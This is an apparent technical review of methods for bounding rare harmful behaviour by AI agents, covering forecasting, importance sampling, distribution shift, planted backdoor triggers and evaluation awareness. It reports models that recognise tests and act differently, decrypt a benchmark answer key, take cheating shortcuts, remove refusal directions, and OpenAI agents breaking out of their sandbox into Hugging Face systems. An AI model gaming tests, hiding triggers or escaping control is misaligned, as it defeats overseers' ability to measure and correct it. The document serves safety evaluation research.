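Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. For most experiments, they measured the probability that a query would elicit one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. This takes little compute, because multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the exact answer without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

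The forecasts, made by fitting a straight line to the top ten scores, were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, instead reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, and it omits the share of underestimates.

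A model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words, so a fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked whether each one contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were much larger than in the main experiment.

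They also forecast misaligned actions. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and combined them with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown, or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. In one question, a government agency lets the model choose between analyzing data for existing policies and creating new ones, which counts as power-seeking. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Their forecast was too low in 24% of cases.

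The line's error was larger when no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%, which is the case where a forecast is most useful. Its average error there was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. When the researchers combined results over ten questions, the bell curve did about as well as the line. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

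These error rates rule out using the forecast as a 95% upper confidence bound, since it was too low in 24% to 34% of cases instead of at most 5%. A lab could add a safety margin, set so that forecasts for its earlier models would have been too low only 5% of the time. That would work only if the new model's riskiest inputs followed the line about as closely as those of its predecessors. The lab would also be extrapolating much further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues went up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 inputs to a billion requires six. They think the method could extend to such scales, but report that it tends to overestimate, more so the further it extrapolates.

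Forecasts were worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. An offensive first word is a minor harm, and other behaviors may be easier to forecast. Still, the method failed over an eightfold extrapolation on natural prompts, so a lab needs to check it for each new behavior and source of inputs before relying on it.

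### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The forecast needs elicitation probabilities as small as 10^-6, and measuring one of those by repetition would take millions of answers to a single input. Importance sampling reduces that number. The lab draws answers from a different model, the proposal, which produces the harmful behavior more often. It then corrects for the difference. For k sampled answers x₁, …, xₖ, the estimate is

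p̂ = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P(xᵢ) and Q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original model and the proposal give to that exact answer. The lab can calculate both by multiplying token probabilities.

Suppose the original model answers an input harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal does so half the time. In the ideal case, the proposal makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, so each one gets a weight of 1/5,000. Out of 100 answers from the proposal, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is (50 × 1/5,000)/100, or 1 in 10,000. In 100 answers from the original model, the lab would most likely see no harmful ones.

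Angell and colleagues make their proposal by steering the model, which means changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They average the activations over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, and take the difference as the direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction gives a copy that refuses less. But if the copy differs too much from the original, the weights become very uneven and the estimate unreliable. So they also blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and search for the settings that give the most stable estimates.

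The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, about 500 for probabilities around 10^-4. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to ordinary questions. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request and excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples, so it is weak evidence of accuracy far below 10^-4. One of the paper's estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10^-12, which is too small to check by repeated sampling.

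The same researchers used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimate rose from about 1 in a million for the original to 19% for the worst rewording. When the researchers directly sampled 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. The elicitation probability of one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the underlying request.

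Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest elicitation probabilities in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than the task a lab faces, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of feeding accurate estimates for individual inputs into the forecast of Jones and colleagues.

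### Reaching one in a billion

Steering requires examples of the unwanted behavior, and choosing its settings requires some harmful answers. For a failure that occurs once in a billion answers, a lab may have none. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the proposal without such examples. They start with a copy of the model and train it to increase a substitute signal, which they can calculate from token probabilities even when no failure occurs. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal might be the probability of issuing the delete command. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and it grows stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, they draw fresh samples from the copy and apply the formula above.

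They tested this on 319 rare events, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. For events with probabilities below 10^-7 on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the truth. For events between 10^-8 and 10^-7, plain sampling would have taken over 800 times as much computing on average, even counting the computing used to train the proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that repeatedly modifies a sampled text and favors changes that raise a score. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no instances of events rarer than about 10^-5.

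The efficiency gains were much smaller for events that required three different tokens, at most 35-fold, and plain sampling was more efficient for the more common of these events. The larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the longest outputs were 50 tokens. A 200-step agent session can contain many thousands of tokens. Since each token multiplies the importance weight by a factor, small differences between the copy and the original can compound into extremely uneven weights.

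Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), do not use importance weights. They blend a model with a version of it that has the refusal direction removed. At each token, they average the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, giving weight α to the original and 1 − α to the altered version. At low α the blend often complies with harmful requests, so a few samples are enough to measure the compliance rate. They found that below a rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They fit that line and extend it to α = 1, the original model. If the blend complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line would predict a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

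Pernice and Aranguri tried this with Qwen 3 4B on requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling with the altered model as the proposal. That comparison measures how well a method ranks requests by risk, but a certificate needs the rates themselves. A method can rank requests correctly while underestimating every rate by the same factor. They also note that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

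The savings of 10 to 20, 30 and 800 times can't be used to rank the three methods, because they are based on different models, failures and measures of accuracy. All three methods also require access to the model's internals or token probabilities. The lab that built the model has this access, but an outside auditor may not.

### Failures that leave no trace

Each of these methods estimates failures the lab can't observe from failures or near misses it can, and so assumes that the two are related. But suppose the agent does B almost every time a session contains one particular phrase, and essentially never otherwise. If the phrase occurs in one session in ten million, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the lab's 10,000 sessions contains it, while about 100 of a year's billion sessions will. The elicitation probabilities of all the other sessions may be tiny and lie on a perfect line, in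 which case the forecast would be low and look reliable.

Any kind of input that makes up between 1 in 300 million and 1 in 200,000 of the example's sessions has at least a 95% chance of being absent from the test and at least a 95% chance of turning up during the year. These figures assume that sessions are independent. Because many of the lab's sessions share a scenario, kinds of input more common than this could also be missing from the test.

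Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately built such a case. They told a language model to keep a password secret and scored how likely each of many prompts was to extract it. A computer search had optimized 0.32% of the prompts to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a larger set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast from the test set was usually too low. They note that a better formula would not help if scores on common inputs carry little information about the rare ones.

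Importance sampling can miss failures in a similar way. Suppose that, for one input, the original model has two ways of doing B. It emails the data with probability 10^-8 and uploads it to a public website with probability 10^-5. The proposal emails the data half the time but uploads it only once in a billion answers. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain many emails and no upload, and the lab will report about 10^-8, a thousandth of the true figure. About once in a million runs, an upload will appear with a weight of 10,000 and raise the estimate to 10, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates average to the true probability over all possible runs, but practically any single run will give the lab a wrong figure.

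Repeating the estimate would not expose the error, because the runs would give similar results. Yang and colleagues likewise say of their own method that similar weights on the failures that appeared do not establish that the proposal covers the ones that did not. The choice of what to look for is especially important with their substitute signal, because a signal based on the email tool would steer training toward emails and could make uploads even rarer in the copy than in the original. A lab can reduce the risk by using several proposals built in different ways and by checking whether the method recovers a rare failure that the lab has deliberately trained into a test model, but neither step covers a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

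Another option is to search for rare inputs directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts that cause severe behavior occur, without access to the model's internals. The researchers must choose a distribution of prompts in advance to define this probability, and that distribution may not match what users send.

A high forecast is therefore more useful to a lab than a low one. If the line predicts that some inputs will elicit B reliably, the lab has a reason to investigate before release. If the forecast is low, the lab should not lower the ceiling from its clean test. That ceiling holds whatever shape the tail has, as long as the sessions were independent draws from the source. In the example, the certificate could report the forecast of 1,300 sessions a year next to the ceiling, but only as an estimate that depends on the line continuing.

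Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, and train the model to reduce the gap between the worst scores forecast from the test set and the actual worst scores in the large set. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks much less likely. A gentler version, which barely changed the model, cut the error about threefold on the toxic WildChat prompts.

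Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model might learn not to reveal the password there but still reveal it later. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. But they tested the trained models only on the kinds of input used in training, so the improvement may not extend to a phrase nobody thought to include.

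## Carrying a test result over to real use

A clean test alone does not limit the failure rate in real use. To apply its ceiling of 3 in 10,000 to customers' sessions, the lab needs an assumption about how those sessions relate to the test. The simplest one limits how much more common any input can become after release.

### A ceiling from two numbers

T(x) is the probability that the test source produces input x, U(x) is the probability that the use source produces it, and f(x) is the input's elicitation probability. The failure rate in the test is the sum of T(x)·f(x) over all inputs, and the failure rate in use is the sum of U(x)·f(x).

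Now assume that no input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, apart from exceptions that together make up at most a share s of use. For all the other inputs, U(x) is at most w·T(x), so their part of the second sum is at most w times the failure rate in the test. The exceptions add at most s, even if every one of them leads to B. Therefore

failure rate in use ≤ w × (failure rate in the test) + s.

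With w = 50 and s = 1%, the lab's ceiling of 3 in 10,000 is multiplied by 50 to give 1.5%, and adding 1% brings it to 2.5%. That is 25 million sessions a year instead of 300,000. If the grader catches only 80% of cases, the ceiling rises to 2.9%. If each of the 400 scenarios also counts only once, it rises to about 48%.

More testing lowers only the first term. After a million clean trials, the ceiling would still be slightly above 1%, because it can't fall below s. To lower s, the lab has to extend the test to the missing kinds of input or keep the agent away from them, for example with a filter that passes unfamiliar sessions to a person. Unfamiliar sessions that the filter misses still count toward s.

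*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) mentions another linking assumption, based on total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of inputs under two sources. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate in the test by at most this distance. The approach works well when the sources are nearly identical. But suppose that German-language sessions make up 1% of the test and 50% of use, and that the sources are otherwise alike. The distance is then 49%, which gives a ceiling of about 49%, while the first formula, with w = 50 and s = 0, gives 1.5%.

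### Estimating the two numbers

A session of 200 steps almost never occurs twice, so the lab can't estimate w for each input. It can instead group sessions by language, task, tools and length, and divide each group's share of real use by its share of the test. The largest ratio serves as w, and s is the share of real use in groups missing from the test. If 299 randomly drawn customer sessions all belong to groups that the lab tested, s is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The result depends on the ceiling in the test, w and s, so if each estimate holds with 95% confidence, the lab can claim only 85% confidence in the result.

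Sorting sessions into groups adds the assumption that real sessions in a group fail no more often than test sessions in the same group. This could be wrong if, for example, the lab's invoicing tests use tidy files while customers upload scans with handwritten notes. Narrower groups make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer test sessions in each. If the lab treats each of its 400 scenarios as a separate group, it has 25 sessions per group, and 25 sessions without a failure support an upper limit on that group's failure rate no lower than 11%.

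A single session belongs to many groups with different failure rates, and statistics alone does not determine which group's rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. The average over all drivers may be reassuring, but an owner in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, with a ceiling of 2.5% on B over all customers' sessions, a customer who accounts for one session in 40 could still see B in every session, so that customer needs a ceiling for sessions like their own.

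Public safety benchmarks are a poor match for ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, measuring similarity both by word frequencies and by a neural network's representation of each prompt. Benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. On measures that compare whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from real use (0.014 to 0.020), so agreement between them does not show how well either represents customers.

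Part of this gap is unavoidable, because prompts about one subject resemble each other more than they resemble requests on all subjects. The figures also can't be converted into w or s. An average similarity can't be used to tell whether some common kind of request is missing from the test. Kaur adds that the real queries represent ordinary use only. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from ordinary use and close to what attackers send, as its designers intend, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

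### Tests on real traffic

A lab can avoid much of this estimation by drawing its test inputs from real use. If it picks 10,000 of last month's sessions at random and runs the new agent on them, the test source and last month's use are nearly the same, so w is close to 1 and s is close to 0. OpenAI researchers Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed a version of this in 2025. They take a real conversation, remove the last answer, and have the new model write a replacement.

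The earlier answers still come from the old model, however. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use, and found that the judgment depended partly on which model had written the answers. That factor explained 11% of the variation in scores, and still explained 8% to 11% when they regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, which a lab with earlier models of its own can do.

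Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. A recorded web page or file system can't respond to an action that the old agent never took, so the lab has to simulate the response, which makes the session partly artificial. Customers may also give a more capable agent tasks that they never gave its predecessor. Releasing the agent to a small group first avoids both problems, because those sessions are real.

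Even a perfect sample of last month's traffic represents only last month. Customers find new uses, the lab adds tools, and websites change without any action by the lab or its customers. Suppose a new kind of use starts at 0.1% of sessions and doubles every month. After seven months it makes up about 13% of sessions, and a certificate based on s = 1% has been wrong since the fourth month. The lab therefore has to keep sampling real sessions for as long as the certificate applies, and withdraw or revise it when the measured s exceeds the stated one.

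No fixed w covers attacks, because an attacker who finds an input that leads to B can send it as often as they like, however rarely the test source would produce it. The lab can count all attack sessions toward s and assume they all succeed. If attacks make up one session in 1,000, this adds 0.1%, or a million sessions a year. But attackers control their share, and one person with a script could send a million sessions. A rate is also the wrong measure if a single success would be a disaster. A certificate based on random sampling should either explicitly exclude attackers or rely on separate evidence about them.

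### When a trigger is rare in tests and common in use

The formula gives no useful upper bound when an agent's behavior depends on a feature that almost never appears in the test but appears in most customers' sessions. Srivastava analyzes this case for black-box testers, who see only inputs and outputs. The agent behaves exactly like a safe one unless the input contains a trigger, which can be any feature or combination of features. The trigger appears with probability ε in the test and δ in use.

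Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000, δ is 50%, and the agent does B whenever the trigger is present. Its failure rate in use is 50%, while a safe agent's is 0. If the lab's 10,000 test sessions are independent, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains the trigger, and the lab then has the same record for both agents. Any failure rate it estimates from that record is off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them. Averaged over all possible sets of 10,000 sessions, including those that contain the trigger, the error for one of the agents is still at least 22 points.

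Srivastava's first theorem is a general version of this argument. It covers passive testers, who draw m inputs at random from the test source. For at least one of the two agents, the average error is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m,

where L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger (1 in this example). The formula gives 11 points here, half as much as the direct argument, because the general proof is less tight. As long as mε is at most 1/6, the error is at least 5δL/24.

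An upper confidence bound has the same problem as an estimate. To hold for the unsafe agent in 95% of tests, it would have to be at least 50% after nearly every clean test. The earlier ceiling of 2.5% is consistent with this because it relies on a linking assumption that the example violates. Under that assumption, with w = 50 and s = 1%, a trigger that rare in the test could appear in at most 1.05% of use.

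Another theorem shows that a passive tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to draw at least one trigger with probability 1 − η, where ε is the probability that any one query is a trigger. For ε = 10^-5 and 95% detection (η = 0.05), that is about 300,000 queries. This is the rule of three solved for the number of queries. The lab can't use it to plan a sufficient test without knowing ε, and the trigger may be rarer than the lab assumes.

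An adaptive tester can try any input and choose each query based on earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava constructs a trigger with no pattern. A random hash function assigns each possible input to the trigger set with probability ε. Earlier misses then don't help the tester choose where to look next, so m queries find a trigger with probability at most mε. The worst-case average error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

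This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it has ε in place of δ. A trigger scattered evenly over all inputs is on average as rare in use as in the test. With ε = 10^-5 and 10,000 queries, the guaranteed error is about 2 in a million, far below the lab's ceiling of 3 in 10,000. The theorem therefore shows that clever searching can't reliably beat random sampling at finding patternless triggers, but it does not show that the failure rate in use could be far higher than in the test.

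These theorems depend largely on the assumptions that the tester has no sample of real use and that the agent gives no sign of the trigger on other inputs. If the tester had ten real sessions, the passive example would fail, because the sample would have a more than 99.9% chance of containing a trigger with δ = 50%. If the agent did give signs on other inputs, a tester could use near misses to get closer to the trigger. Real triggers are also likely to have some structure, such as a language, a date or a type of customer, which a tester can guess and try. Srivastava states that the results concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The results still show that anyone certifying a model from black-box tests must rule out such a worst case on other grounds.

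### Green, grue and safe

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds not examined before that date.

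The lab's test results likewise fit two descriptions of its agent, "never does B" and "does B only in sessions with a feature that no test contained". More tests without that feature can't show which is correct. Goodman's answer was that people should make predictions using words that have served well in past predictions, and "green" has a long record of such use that "grue" lacks.

That answer helps less with AI agents. Emeralds can't react to an examination, so nobody has a reason to expect grue ones. A language model may be able to recognize a test, and developers train models largely in situations that resemble tests. So there is a known way that an agent could come to behave differently in use than in tests. But unlike Goodman's observer, the lab can add a suspected feature to its test sessions and see whether the behavior changes.

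### Planted triggers and what they assume

A person with access to training can also plant a trigger deliberately. The simplest trigger is a password: the agent does B only when its input contains a particular random 128-bit string. A tester who makes 10^15 attempts has about a 3 in 10^24 chance of finding the string, but someone who knows it can trigger B in every session.

Srivastava proves a similar result with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the trigger is present when the function turns π into x. Random test inputs almost never contain the trigger. Someone with the key can calculate a matching π for any x, so δ can be 100%. A tester with realistic computing power and no key has almost no chance of telling the agent from a safe one.

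The theorem also requires that the tester can't compute the function in the forward direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, calculate x and have a trigger. Once the function is hidden, the password gives the same black-box result without any cryptographic assumption, because the tester can only guess. One-way functions matter more when testers can read the model's weights. If the weights contain only the scrambled form of a password, a tester may notice the check but still can't work out the password. *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022), which Srivastava cites, shows that under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant triggers that others can't feasibly detect.

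These assumptions are worth checking because OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of a related one in October 2026. That assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Srivastava's passive and adaptive theorems count queries, so they hold however fast computers become. The trapdoor theorem assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse the function. The refutations do not settle whether one-way functions exist, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which remains an open question.

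Ordinary customers would never produce a planted trigger of this kind by accident, so it is a threat only if someone plants it and someone uses it. To rule out such a trigger, a lab has to rely on evidence about who could change the training data, the code and the weights, because clean test sessions provide almost no evidence that it is absent.

### How well models recognize tests

A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each, even without a planted trigger. Li and colleagues measured this test awareness in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from and combined the answers into a score. The reported figure for each model is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition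 gives 1. The figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model tested did best.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard these figures as an upper limit on what models recognize unprompted. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real-use transcripts also came from public sources, so they may differ from any one company's traffic.

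*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. Some models also state in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document it published with the model, reported that the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may still recognize a test without mentioning it.

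A rough calculation shows that a model could make a certificate wrong without recognizing tests perfectly. Suppose a model scores each session for how real it looks, the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, and the model separates the two at 0.89. If it does B only when the score exceeds a threshold that one test session in 100,000 exceeds, it will do B in about 0.6% of real sessions. The lab's test would still be clean 90% of the time, while customers would see B in almost 6 million sessions a year, about 19 times the ceiling of 3 in 10,000. The bell curves are an assumption, and nobody has shown that a model behaves this way.

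The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%, a measure of how much their obedience depended on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness voiced in a model's reasoning had limited effect on its behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), by contrast, describes experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase covert actions.

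Newer models may react more strongly to being told they are in a test. In November 2026, peralice ran Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts an agent to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but a fivefold difference would be enough to make a test result misleading.

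Anthropic's own audits suggest the same thing, though they measure something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, reviewers with access to the model's internals linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction.

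A test can make a model look better or worse than it will be in real use. The model may behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it concludes that a simulated action harms nobody. When a test measures its abilities, it may deliberately underperform or exploit the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answer key, so its score overstated its search ability.

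Anthropic has also suppressed test awareness inside a model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The effect of test awareness may therefore differ between behaviors, so a lab would have to repeat the experiment for B. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

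A clean result from tests that the agent recognized is still valid for the test source, but the lab can't carry it over to sessions that the agent takes to be real. Suppose the agent recognized 80% of the 10,000 test sessions. The remaining 2,000 support a failure-rate ceiling of 15 in 10,000 for sessions that do not look like tests, provided that they are independent and otherwise resemble real use. To count the unrecognized sessions, the lab needs a way to detect unspoken awareness, and errors in that method would weaken the ceiling further. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

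Making tests more realistic helps against an agent that behaves well only when it notices a test, but it helps less against one that assumes it is always being tested and misbehaves only when certain that it is not. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, call the recognition of real use "deployment awareness" and propose making real use look more like a test. In Srivastava's terms, this would lower δ, because fewer real sessions would contain the trigger. The proposal is at an early stage and relies on the agent staying uncertain throughout every session where it could do harm.

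A lab can also measure the effect directly by running the same sessions with and without signs of a test. But if B never occurs in either version, the comparison gives no ratio for adjusting the ceiling. The lab would then have to measure the effect on a more common behavior, as peralice did with shortcuts, and argue that B responds the same way.

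## Testing agents over long tasks

In the calculations so far, a session has counted as one input. But the lab writes only the first instruction, the files and the settings, and the agent's own actions produce most of the rest. If the agent opens one web page instead of another at step 3, it reads different text at step 4 and may be working on a different problem by step 50. With just two plausible choices at each of 200 steps, one starting situation can lead to about 10^60 different sessions, so the agent will reach many situations that no tester wrote down.

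The distribution of inputs therefore depends on the agent itself. Two agents that start from the same 10,000 situations read different inputs from the second step on, and retraining an agent changes which situations it reaches as well as what it does in them. A lab can still treat each session as one trial, because the zero-failure bound only requires whole sessions to be independent draws, however strongly the steps within a session depend on each other. Problems arise when the lab counts steps instead of sessions, or when customers' sessions run longer than the tested ones.

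### From steps to sessions

If the agent does B with probability p at every step, whatever happened before, then a session of T steps contains B with probability

1 − (1 − p)^T,

which is close to p × T as long as that product is small. At one in a million per step, the risk is 0.02% over 200 steps and 63% over a million steps.

The example's 10,000 clean sessions of 200 steps contain two million clean steps. If the lab treats the steps as independent trials and the grader as perfect, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.5 in a million per step. Over 200 steps, that adds up to 3 in 10,000 per session, the same ceiling the lab already had, so counting steps instead of sessions adds no evidence.

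For sessions of 2,000 steps, the same per-step figure gives 3 in 1,000, or three million sessions a year if all billion sessions are that long. This is correct only if the risk per step stays constant. The general formula is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T),

where h_t is the probability that B first occurs at step t, given that it has not occurred before. The clean test limits the average of h₁ to h₂₀₀ to about 1.5 in a million, even if the steps depend on each other. It provides no direct evidence about h₂₀₁ to h₂₀₀₀, because no test session got that far. The ceiling for longer sessions therefore depends on what the lab assumes about the later steps.

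| Assumption about the risk per step | Ceiling for a session of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|
| It falls to zero after step 200 | 3 in 10,000 |
| It stays constant | 3 in 1,000 |
| It grows in proportion to the step number | 3 in 100 |
| None | 100% |

The lab can avoid the assumption by dividing its two million steps into 1,000 sessions of 2,000 steps each. If all the sessions are clean, the ceiling for long sessions is 3 in 1,000, the same as before, but it now holds however the risk changes during a session. The disadvantage is that the lab tries only a tenth as many starting situations, which raises its ceiling for short sessions.

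The simple formula is less misleading when risk differs between sessions than when it changes within them. Suppose some starting situations are riskier than others, but each has a constant risk per step. The riskiest sessions then tend to fail early, so extrapolating from short sessions gives a ceiling on the risk of failure in long ones that is too high rather than too low.

### Why the risk per step changes

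There is evidence that risk can grow during a long task. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible, some of which tried increasingly risky strategies as they put more effort into reasoning. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. A test that stops after 200 steps may end while a stuck agent is still trying legitimate approaches.

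Some failures also need several steps. Suppose B requires the agent to have opened a private file and connected to an outside address, and each happens independently in one step out of 100,000. Both happen in about one in 250,000 sessions of 200 steps, but in about one in 2,500 sessions of 2,000 steps. A tenfold increase in length raises the risk about a hundredfold, even though neither event is more likely at any given step. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversations, where a filter that checks each exchange separately can approve every message while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. A grader that judges single steps would miss such failures too, so graders have to read whole sessions.

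Earlier steps can change how a model interprets later ones. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic showed copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the preceding steps. The copies were much more likely to take the results as evidence of a real system. Testing the model on isolated steps would therefore have made its behavior hours into the task look better than it was.

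Memory extends this dependence beyond a single session. If the agent keeps notes on each customer, a mistake in one session can lead to B many sessions later. A test that starts every session with an empty memory covers only each customer's first session. To cover later sessions, the lab would have to treat a customer's whole history as one trial. If it arranged its 10,000 sessions as 100 histories of 100 sessions each, finding no B would support a ceiling of 3% on the rate of B per history.

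### Certifying whole conversations

Researchers have begun to certify whole conversations of several turns in this way. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, includes a certificate that a model refuses to give harmful answers throughout a three-turn conversation. The procedure uses a graph of questions designed to elicit harm. It picks the first question at random from the whole graph and each later one at random from the previous question's neighbors, skipping any it has already asked. At each turn, the model receives the full conversation so far. If 299 conversations sampled this way contained no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%.

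That ceiling would apply to conversations drawn from the graph. In a second version, the next question depends on whether the model complied with the current one, and the graph is a handmade set of seven questions. These allow at most 343 sequences of three, so a lab could try them all several times. The certificate would still cover random variation in the model's answers, but no question outside the seven. The adaptive version shows that the sampling method works when a model's behavior influences its later inputs. Each conversation remains an independent draw, even though two models tested the same way will face different questions.

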